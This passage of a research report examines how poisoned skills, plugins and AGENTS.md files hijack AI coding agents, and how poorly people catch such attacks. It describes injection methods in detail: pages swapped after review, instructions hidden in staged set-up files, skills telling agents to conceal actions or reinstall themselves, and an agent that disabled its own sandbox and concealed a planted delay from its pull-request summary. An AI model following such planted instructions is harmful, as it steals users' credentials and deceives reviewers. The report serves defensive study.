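Hoppe points out that none of this would have to change if the skill were honest. The only thing wrong was the address of the documentation, which had "stitch" in its name but belonged to AIR. Google hosts the real tool on its own domain. The address was at the end of the file, far from the instruction at the beginning to trust it.

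Hoppe concludes that anyone who doesn't already know where Google hosts Stitch has no chance of noticing the wrong address. That is a little too strong, because a reviewer could search for the tool and compare addresses. But they would have to do this for every product and link in every skill they considered, including links that look normal.

Instructions to hide something from the user deserve more suspicion. The Rules File Backdoor contained one, as did the email skill that copied messages to an attacker. Zenity (2026), a company that sells security software for agents, describes a skill that replaced Claude's own tool for creating skills without telling the user. Another skill contained instructions for the agent to change its system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it.

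A reviewer can't reject every skill that limits what the agent reports, though, because developers often ask agents to be brief or to stop requesting permission for trivial steps. The reviewer has to consider what the user would fail to learn. Not mentioning a font choice saves the user some reading, but if the agent doesn't mention a new program, the user has no chance to refuse it.

A trustworthy-looking program can also mislead a reviewer. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign, discovered by AIR, in which an attacker had been publishing supposedly better versions of popular skills since July. Each included a renamed copy of the genuine updater for Notepad++, a well-known text editor. The updater had a valid digital signature, which shows who made a program and that nobody has changed it since. Anyone who checked only that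 signature would have found nothing wrong, but when the updater started, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, and that file installed malware.

On 26 November 2026, AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the files, 413 of them forks. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where its listing showed that it had passed three security audits.

### Text kept somewhere else

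The brand-landingpage skill needed no malicious code because its makers could put the harmful instructions on the page it linked to (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR researchers Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published their account of the experiment on 22 June 2026.

1. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. The collection's maintainers merged it after a few days, so people who found the skill there saw the popularity of the whole collection.
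2. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who were less likely than programmers to examine a skill file.
3. The link in the skill led to genuine Stitch documentation at this stage. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that skills.sh uses, all marked the skill as safe.
4. After enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page had instructions for the agent to download and run a script.
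5. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR used these messages to count the agents it had reached.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. An attacker could have used the same script to read files or enter company systems that the agents had access to.

Hoppe later compared AIR's account with the traces the experiment left on GitHub. The traces confirm how the skill got into the collection, but not what happened on users' machines.

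| Part of the account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The skill's wording and its links to the imitation site | Hoppe read the file, which was still in the collection on 23 September |
| The skill's acceptance into the collection | Hoppe found the pull request and its review on GitHub |
| Preparation in less than an hour | AIR's statement |
| The scanners' verdicts on this skill | AIR's statement |
| The replacement of the linked page | AIR's statement |
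| 26,000 agents, including corporate ones | AIR's statement |

AIR's figure of 26,000 agents calls for the most caution. Nobody outside the company has confirmed it, and the same report promoted a managed marketplace for skills that AIR was launching. The number of people may also be lower, since one person may run several agents. But the evidence that the method works doesn't depend on this figure, because the security company Trail of Bits had independently got malicious skills past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

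The skill could pass because the scanners inspected only the files in the package. A human reviewer who opened the link to the documentation would still have found a harmless page, because the page was replaced after the review and before the agent read it. Security researchers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use". According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation warns of it for skills that fetch outside material.

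Many add-ons depend on outside text in this way. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, that took instructions from unverified sources. Most of those sources may be honest, but the instructions they supply could change without anyone editing the add-ons themselves.

A link can also become dangerous even if the skill's author meant no harm. Authors often use an invented address as a placeholder in an example, and somebody else may own or later register that domain. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found such domains in the 349 skills and in 359,000 GitHub files. The scam redirects were cloaked, or shown only to selected visitors, and Manifold observed them on macOS. A reviewer who opened one of these links on another kind of machine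 might have seen nothing suspicious.

### Text that changes after the review

An attacker who controls a skill's repository can wait for people to trust the skill and then change its files. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign of this kind on skills.sh. The attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its helpful skills, into a GitHub account with a similar name.

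| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copied the Paperclip repository |
| 5 July | The copied skills, still harmless, first appeared in skills.sh's records, one with 2,264 installs |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to the software in the repository but left the skill files alone |
| 11 July | The attacker added a malicious set-up document in seven places, and the skills reached eighth place on the registry's daily trending list |
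| 30 July | The attacker added code that ran when somebody installed the copied software |
| 1 August | Zenity's researchers noticed the skills, which were still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

Someone who reviewed the skill files on 5 July would have correctly found nothing wrong with them. Six days later, the same listings led to poisoned files and kept their install counts from before the change.

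Even after 11 July, a reviewer who read quickly could have missed the attack. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The malicious instructions were in the set-up document, which the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills didn't refer to this document directly but sent the agent to another skill that did. The attacker exploited the way agents load skills in stages, so a reviewer had to follow each reference from file to file to find the malicious instructions.

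The document also read like official documentation. It presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against the genuine package. The set-up steps made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. This program searched up to 127 locations for SSH keys, cloud passwords and other credentials.

By 2 August, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. Vercel counts installs rather than people, and the total combines several skills from one repository, so one person could account for many installs. Automated systems or the attacker may also have produced some of the count, since there were 2,264 installs on the first day of records, three days after the attacker made the copy. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the malware affected.

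The same attacker also put two ordinary packages on PyPI with a similar credential stealer inside. Somebody identified one in less than two hours and the other in less than one, while the poisoned skills lasted three weeks. Established scanning of new PyPI uploads probably explains much of the difference. The packages also contained the stealer itself, whereas the skills contained only instructions to fetch it.

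The takedown didn't remove existing copies, so people who had installed one of the skills have to delete it by hand, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. But a developer who made a copy before 11 July and never updated it would have avoided the malicious set-up document.

Zenity reports that another malicious skill had more than 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months while it climbed into the top 150 on a popular registry. Zenity found its cases by running skills in an isolated environment with fake credentials as bait, and it now offers this as a free service alongside its paid products. Such a test can expose a remote program that a reader wouldn't see. But as with reading the file, the result depends on when it's done, so a test of the Paperclip skill files on 5 July would have found no malicious instructions.

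### When a pinned version can still change

The usual protection against later changes is pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact reviewed version. Without pinning, anyone who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever the repository contains at that moment (Red Hat, 2026). A plugin is a package that can combine skills, hooks, scripts and tool servers.

Plugin marketplaces can pin a plugin by its commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint that Git calculates from a version's content and history. If anyone changes a file, the new version has a different hash. A marketplace can therefore record the hash of the version its reviewers approved, and the agent can install that version even if the owner has published newer ones.

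On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that four major coding agents didn't fully check these pins, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents asked Git for the approved version but never verified that they had received it. Git lets people refer to a version by its hash or by the name of a branch (a line of development). Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that the owner of a plugin's repository could use the approved hash as a branch name. Git would then supply the code on that branch, while the agent reported installing the pinned version. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, had a variant of the flaw that didn't depend on the branch name.

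Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that a user had already installed with a malicious one. The attacker had to control the plugin's repository. They could be the original author, someone who had taken over an account, or a new maintainer, as in the event-stream attack.

Marketplaces could block part of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like hashes. But that would exclude other hosts the agents officially support, and it wouldn't stop the variant in Gemini CLI. To fix the flaw fully, each agent had to check that the version it received was the one it had asked for. AIR reported the flaw to the companies in June, and their responses differed.

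| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix when AIR disclosed the flaw |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product instead of fixing it and directed users to its successor, Antigravity |

*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that Copilot still had no fix on 21 September. AIR sells a marketplace that it says protected its customers from the flaw, so it had a commercial reason to publicise it. But Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

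A correctly verified pin would have protected people who had approved the Paperclip skills before 11 July, because the malicious set-up document wasn't in the version they approved. It wouldn't have protected users of brand-landingpage, because AIR changed only the web page that the skill linked to, and the skill's files still matched the version that the reviewers had approved.

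## How well do people judge what they allow an agent to do?

Someone who has installed a poisoned file may still be able to stop the attack by refusing an action the agent proposes or by noticing something odd in its work. In experiments, most people miss these chances. But the participants were supervising an agent that was already running, and judging a file before installing it may be a different task.

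### Noticing that an agent is working against its user

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an attacker has manipulated their agent. They built a platform, HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where 303 participants did realistic jobs with an agent's help. Each participant completed three of nine scenarios, such as ranking job applicants, answering email or planning a trip. Every scenario contained an attack. In the hiring task, for example, hidden text in one applicant's CV made the agent exaggerate that person's qualifications. The researchers explained the attacks only afterwards.

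The study counted participants as perceiving an attack if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and as identifying it only if they also correctly described how it worked. With the weakest warning, the perception rate was 8.6% and the identification rate 2.7%. The first measure would count somebody who merely disliked the wording of a letter, and the second would miss anyone who was suspicious enough to stop the agent but didn't know what the attacker had done. Neither shows how many people would have stopped the agent in time. The study also had no attack-free tasks, so we can't tell how often participants would have raised a false alarm.

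The paper reports that 8.6% of participants in the group with the weakest warning noticed something, but this is probably a share of tasks. The results table lists 183 people in that group, who would have done 549 tasks in total. 47 of 549 tasks is 8.6%, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that figure. Elsewhere the paper gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99, but the overall perception rate of 14.1% fits only the sizes in the results table (183, 60 and 60). Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack.

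In one scenario that closely resembles a poisoned instruction file attack, the researchers put a malicious developer guide among the documents that a coding agent consulted. When a participant asked how to add a package to a project, the agent followed the guide and recommended a typosquatted package. General users noticed something wrong in 8.1% of cases, and participants with advanced computing or coding expertise noticed in none. In a second coding scenario, a comment in a job applicant's code distorted the agent's assessment of the code. General users noticed in 13.5% of cases and the experts in 9.1%.

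Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's output and assume that it worked honestly. The evidence for a real difference between experts and general users is thin. The percentages in the package scenario would fit three of 37 general users and none of 22 experts noticing the attack. If expertise made no difference, all three people who noticed would still be general users about a quarter of the time. Across all the scenarios with the weakest warning, the two groups' rates differed only slightly, at 9.6% and 6.8%. A safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection. Participants who were sure they could spot an AI system's mistakes perceived about as many attacks as those who weren't.

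### Which warnings helped

The researchers gave each participant one of three warnings.

| Warning | Attacks perceived |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start of the session | 8.6% |
| An icon and reminder with every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 24% of the people who got the opening notice remembered seeing it. The interrupting alert worked best where participants could check the output quickly. Compared with the opening notice, it raised the perception rate from 9.8% to 50% for web searches and from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters. The rate rose less for travel plans (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%), probably because checking a fare or the origin of a message takes more work.

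A product would have trouble matching even these results. The researchers knew what the attacks looked like because they had planted them, whereas a real alert depends on a program that can recognise an attack it hasn't seen before. The two stronger warnings also often made participants who missed the attack trust agents more. One computing professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

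### What developers can see, and when they look closely

Few of the HAT-Lab participants were supervising an agent in their own line of work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied software practitioners who do. They interviewed 18 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

These practitioners mostly understood their agents through what they could observe. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% read its logs or displayed reasoning. They could see much less of how the agent chose its steps, which files it read, and what any sub-agents (helpers started by the main agent) were doing. Although 73.0% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, 62.6% sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed.

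Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. How closely they looked depended heavily on what the agent was requesting permission to do.

| More scrutiny | Less scrutiny |
|---|---|
| The agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) | Similar requests have become familiar (33.6%) |
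| The request is unexpected (63.6%) | There are too many requests to read |
| The project is for work, not personal (30.8%) | A deadline is close |
| The agent is outside a controlled environment | The agent is in a sandbox |

The rows without percentages come from the interviews. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

Only some of these habits would help against a poisoned file. A sudden request to delete a folder would probably make many developers stop. But attackers usually present their instructions as an ordinary part of the job, so the request may not look unexpected. Also, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, which seems harmless but is enough to open a file of access keys. Sending the keys out takes another step, which the developer may or may not be asked to approve.

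People may also be less careful than they say. The practitioners described their own behaviour, and the researchers didn't watch them work. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This matters because a command can steal a file without leaving any trace in the code that the developer later reviews.

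Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, so the correlation doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. It does suggest that warning developers may not be enough to change what they do.

### Where the 93% approval figure comes from

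Articles on agent security often cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite it as a report of approval fatigue. The figure comes from a single clause in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample, period or method. That article describes auto mode as new, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the launch to 24 March 2026. The figure is therefore probably from the months before the launch, when Claude Code by default asked for permission before every shell command and file edit.

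The figure shows that refusals are uncommon, but it doesn't show that people approve dangerous actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful developer might refuse those ten and 60 others for other reasons. A developer who pays no attention might refuse 70 at random and let about nine of the ten dangerous actions through. Both approve 93% of requests. To tell them apart, we would need to know which requests they refused.

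Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives a newer figure of 97%, again without saying how the company measured it. The two figures therefore don't establish that users became less careful between March and August. The article also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently do push back when they have something substantial to consider, although a plan may also give them more to disagree with than a command to run the tests.

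An approval rate covers only the requests that users see, and many requests never reach them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### A test with dangerous commands

The same article describes an experiment that tested whether people refuse dangerous commands, which the approval rate doesn't show. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

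The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. A developer who has approved fifty harmless commands has learned to expect harmless ones, and may approve the next without reading it. Tiredness or boredom could also explain the decline.

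Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little, is a separate problem from habituation. Habituation makes people stop reading permission prompts, but automation bias can lead even someone who has never seen a prompt to expect that they should approve it. A student in the HAT-Lab study described checking only the first few things the agent produced and trusting the rest if those were right.

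The 13.6% may understate how careful developers are with their own machines. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or passwords at risk, and they knew somebody was evaluating them. They may have assumed nothing there could do harm. Anthropic ran the test to support a change to its own product. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about auto mode.

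Willison also describes an attack much like the false prerequisites on ClawHub. In it, the agent follows a package's instructions to fetch model files with a tool that is really malware. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. Anthropic's testers faced obviously dangerous commands, so they would probably have caught even fewer attacks like this one.

### Rules written in advance

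If people judge badly when an agent keeps interrupting them, they might do better by deciding beforehand what to allow. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 scripted actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

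One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
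| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the group with rules and the group with the model was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

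The rules blocked so little because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to them during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that came up. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

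The rule on private information shows how reluctant people were to commit themselves. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything legitimate, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants had also judged some example actions before the simulated day. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example later got a request for the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

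The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more of what they saw. Selection could explain part of the difference, because people who had firmly ruled out a category no longer got questions about it. But selection wouldn't make the group block less overreach in total. The rules group also included people whom Yan recruited after the initial random assignment. When Yan left them out, the difference from the first group was similar, at 25.0 points, although only 16 people with rules remained.

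Some approvals were reasonable. All 31 participants in the rules group who got the question let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The study involved no attacker, and its participants were not developers managing a coding agent. But the difference between a rule that settles a decision and one that postpones it still applies to developers. A developer who sets an agent to ask before every network request postpones the decision until the agent asks, and Anthropic's test suggests they may then approve almost anything.

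### Does this apply to installing a file?

All of these studies concern people judging an agent while it works. Someone choosing a skill from a registry might judge better or worse.

Developers may judge better when they install skills than when they answer permission prompts. They install skills much less often, so they have less chance to become habituated. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that users approve nothing beyond the copy itself when they install a skill. There may therefore be no prompt to ignore. Developers also have no half-finished task waiting on the decision, so they can take an hour over it or ask a colleague.

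But the developer also has less information when judging a skill. A permission prompt names a command or a file, which the developer can compare with the current task. Many of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied relied on that comparison. With a skill, the developer has to imagine what its instructions might lead an agent to do in future tasks, and one decision covers all of them. If the file contains invisible text, the developer won't see it on screen, however carefully they read. Automation bias can also return when the agent recommends the skill.

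Developers' accounts of how they choose ordinary packages suggest that many wouldn't examine a skill's contents closely. In a survey for *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022), npm users named documentation, download counts and stars among the most important factors. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) cites earlier research that found developers judge packages by reputation instead of reviewing the code. If they choose skills the same way, they are relying on signs that attackers have already learned to fake. However, a skill is usually shorter than a package and much of it is in plain language, so people may be more willing to read it.

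No published experiment appears to have given people a mix of harmless and poisoned instruction files and recorded which ones they would install. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (January 2026) listed user studies of how people assess trust as future work. Researchers have run experiments on installation, but with AI assistants instead of people. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) describes one that covered four harnesses, seven models and 12 attack scenarios, in which no combination detected package versions with known flaws.

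The field tests by O'Reilly, Silverfort and AIR counted only the people who installed or ran the test skill. Nobody knows how many others looked at the skill and decided against it, so the tests can't show how often people judged well.

The 8.6% from HAT-Lab and the 13.6% from Anthropic's test are therefore more relevant to what happens after a poisoned file is installed. If an installed skill leads the agent to propose a dangerous command and the harness leaves the decision to the user, the user will probably approve it. Neither figure estimates how many people would recognise a poisoned file before installing it.

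## When can a poisoned file arrive without anyone choosing it?

A poisoned file can reach an agent even if nobody copied, installed or approved it. A web page may save it to a folder, a project may include it, a malicious package may write it, or the agent may fetch it. In the cases documented so far, a person still did something that let the file take effect, such as starting an agent in the wrong folder. But that act counts as choosing the file only if the person knew it could load a stranger's instructions and could reasonably have declined. Most of the acts below don't meet that standard.

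### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an incident on a customer's machine. The company, which sells monitoring for AI agents, got an alert that a coding agent was trying to install function-color, a known malicious npm package. Its researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, found that the agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how it got there. The company's software blocked the installation before any code ran, and npm has since removed the package.

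The attacker had written the file for Codex. It was 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the instruction to install the package near the end. Markovic (2026) says in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that the length and dull tone helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

When the researchers ran the file, Codex first added a tool server to its own settings, with a start-up command that installed the package. These settings apply to every project on the computer, so every later Codex session would run the command. Codex also started a second session with the sandbox and approval requests turned off. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the model wrote the option to turn these off itself, but David (2026), in *AGENTS.md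 in Downloads*, says the instruction was in the file.

It's also unclear how much damage the package would have done. David notes that the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows systems, yet the file relied on a macOS command.

Weizman and Samet tested the attacker's unaltered file in an isolated virtual machine. They ran the real package once and otherwise used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. To test Claude Code, they wrote their own CLAUDE.md, which presented a settings change as setup for a company's internal gateway. After the change, Claude Code sent its requests and the user's login token to the researchers' server. They then used a captured token to access Anthropic's service as that user.

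| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the file | The attacker | The researchers |
| Intended result | The attacker's program runs | The user's login token leaks |
| Success rate | More than 90% | About 50% |

With Claude Code, the researchers also got their own code to run in the same session in about a fifth of attempts, according to KIberblick. The two success rates don't compare the products fairly, because the files were different and were meant to do different things. Still, the researchers found Claude harder to fool. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve such a settings change and often refuses changes that look wrong.

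### How the file could have arrived

The researchers built a web page that saved a file named AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click. David reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval. If an agent is browsing, there may be nobody at the screen to see the notification. In Forever Security's data, about a quarter of agent sessions opened a real browser.

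Operating systems ask for approval before they run a program downloaded from the internet, but they don't do this for a text file. That was reasonable when a text file could do nothing until somebody read it.

The demonstration shows that a website could have planted the customer's file, but it doesn't establish that this happened. The customer might have saved the file and forgotten, or another program might have written it. If somebody downloaded it deliberately, perhaps as useful guidelines, the incident would be an ordinary case of a person accepting a poisoned file.

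Someone still had to start an agent in the Downloads folder, however the file arrived. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there, so the user's earlier decision also covers files that arrive later.

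Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. These customers appear to be companies, so the share among individual developers could be much lower. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company recorded more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started in Downloads. Claude Code also reads instruction files in parent folders, so someone who unpacks a project inside Downloads and works there could load a planted file without starting an agent in Downloads itself.

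The company tells security managers that nobody has to "make a mistake" for the attack to work. That is fair, but somebody still has to start the agent. The user chose where to work, but it would be unfair to say they chose the file, since they may never have known it existed. OpenAI and Anthropic advise people to start agents in a project's own folder. A user who ignores that advice is taking a risk, but many probably see it as a tip for getting better results, not as a security rule.

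### Is there anything to patch?

Forever Security argues that the problem arises because websites can write to a folder whose contents the agent trusts as if the user had put them there. It says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page.

This describes the problem well but understates the two companies' responsibility, since they decide which folders an agent may trust and for how long. A harness could prevent Downloads from being treated as a project, or show the user any new instruction file before loading it. Browser makers face a similar problem, and they warn people about known phishing pages even though displaying a page isn't a bug. Claude Code's frequent refusals also suggest a product's design can make this attack less likely to succeed.

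Neither company had publicly responded to the research by 2 November, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

### Projects that bring their own instructions

Google Cloud describes a real attack that used a settings file in a project called coding-challenge. The file was in the Cursor settings folder, and an editor would read it when somebody opened the project. It was designed to download code from GitHub and run it. Security engines on VirusTotal missed the file for several days, but an analyst at Mandiant, Google's security firm, confirmed that it was malicious. Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking.

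The project's name suggests that the attacker presented it as a programming test for job applicants. If so, a victim who wanted the job had a strong reason to open it.

Agents often ask for permission before they load a stranger's settings, but the question can be misleading. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files*, when someone first started Codex in a folder in February 2026, it asked whether they trusted the contents and warned that "Working with untrusted contents comes with higher risk of prompt injection." If the user chose to continue rather than quit, Codex loaded the project's settings and immediately ran, outside the sandbox, any commands listed there for starting tool servers.

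In PromptArmor's demonstration, an employer opened a project from a fake job candidate. After the employer chose to continue, the settings installed a malicious package, which found a dummy credentials file and sent it to the attacker's server. PromptArmor reported the problem to OpenAI on 14 February and got this reply two days later: "End-user already accepting the risk. This is working intended."

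OpenAI has a point, because the user saw a warning and could have quit. But the warning mentioned prompt injection, which a user might expect the sandbox and later approval requests to catch. It didn't mention that commands would run at once, so the user hadn't necessarily accepted that risk. Anthropic, by contrast, rewrote its warning in response to the similar complaint about start-up hooks in Claude Code.

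The user's answer also carried over when the project changed. A developer could trust a harmless project, fetch an update containing malicious settings, and restart Codex without being asked again. It's fair to say the developer made a poorly informed choice about the first version, but they made no choice about the new settings.

Sometimes the agent asks the user nothing because the user has chosen a mode for unattended work. In *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, Waizman (2026) ran Codex in its non-interactive mode on a project whose AGENTS.md contained an instruction to copy the user's cloud credentials before every task. Waizman asked Codex only to say hello. Codex copied the credentials to another place on the machine, then said hello. It had no network access by default, so an attacker would still have needed a way to collect the copy. Codex now refuses that instruction, but Waizman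 doubts that the fix covers disguised versions.

Waizman says the attack involves no social engineering, since the victim only has to copy the project and run one command. An attacker may never contact the victim. But the victim chose to run the agent without approval requests on a stranger's project. It's fair to call that a choice to give up supervision, provided the victim knows that the agent will follow the project's own instructions.

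Other products have the same weakness. Prompt Security's *When Your Repo Starts Talking* demonstrates an attack in VS Code, which automatically included a project's AGENTS.md in the agent's chat. The agent followed the file and emailed internal data outside the organisation.

### A package that writes the file

A malicious package can create an instruction file after a developer installs the package, so the developer can't review the file beforehand. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this by the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to find weaknesses. The team wrote a malicious library for the programming language Go and used it in a small program that printed a greeting. They asked Codex to change the greeting.

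When Codex built the program, the library checked whether it was running in Codex's environment. It was, so the library wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and keep quiet about it. Codex added the delay and left it out of its summary of the pull request. It also put a comment in the code asking other AI tools not to mention the change. A reviewer who relied on the summary instead of reading the code wouldn't have known about the delay.

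The team reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a malicious package, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair, because the package could already run code on the machine.

The instruction file gives the attacker another advantage, though, because the agent writes the harmful change into the project, where it may remain after the developer removes the package. Colleagues would also see it as part of a change the developer requested. The delay was a harmless example, but an attacker could ask for something worse.

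In this case, the developer only adds the package and later accepts the agent's work. It's reasonable to call adding the package a choice if the developer picked it by name, since they decided to run a stranger's code. It's less reasonable if it came in as a dependency of another package, as flatmap-stream did with event-stream. Either way, the developer didn't choose the instruction file.

An agent could also write the poisoned file. Waizman points out that an agent with few privileges might read untrusted material and then put malicious instructions in an AGENTS.md file, which a more powerful agent would later follow. The person would only have let the first agent write to the folder containing that file.

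### Agents that install skills themselves

An agent with permission to install skills can install a poisoned file before its user knows the file exists. In Silverfort's test, an OpenClaw agent chose a skill because of its inflated score, although it was choosing at the researchers' request. An attacker can also advertise directly to agents.

*Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) describes an attempt to spread a poisoned skill without anyone choosing it, through Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An account called BobVonNeumann presented itself as an agent and recommended a ClawHub skill called bob-p2p-beta to other agents. The skill supposedly gave access to a marketplace for online services, but it contained instructions to store the private keys of the user's cryptocurrency wallet in an unencrypted file, buy a worthless token called $BOB, and send payments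 through the attacker's servers. The same publisher offered an image-generation skill, possibly to look more trustworthy.

The researchers conclude that a person was behind the account, because somebody had to set up the wallets, servers and publisher's account. The attacker posed as an agent to deceive other agents, much as a scammer might pose as a fellow customer.

Somalkar and Regalado say attackers already use this method widely, but they describe only one such campaign in detail. They warn that agents may install skills without human oversight, but don't identify any agent that installed this skill on BobVonNeumann's advice. All the $BOB tokens together were worth only about $2,400, which suggests that few people or agents had bought them. The case is good evidence that someone tried to recruit agents, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked.

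Evidence of unattended installation is better for ordinary packages. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports on researchers who examined 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files, which websites publish for language models to read. On 120 sites, these files pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that would contact their server when run. They got a response within an hour. As with react-codeshift, an attacker could have registered the names first.

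When an agent installs a skill by itself, the only thing a person has done is give it permission to do so. In the BobVonNeumann case, somebody would also have had to give the agent access to a wallet. If a person deliberately turns off approval requests and connects their money, it's fair to say they chose to let the agent act alone, but they didn't choose the skill, which may not have existed when they gave permission. Others may never have chosen to let the agent act alone, because they kept the product's default settings.

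## How many shared skills are malicious, and can scanners find them?

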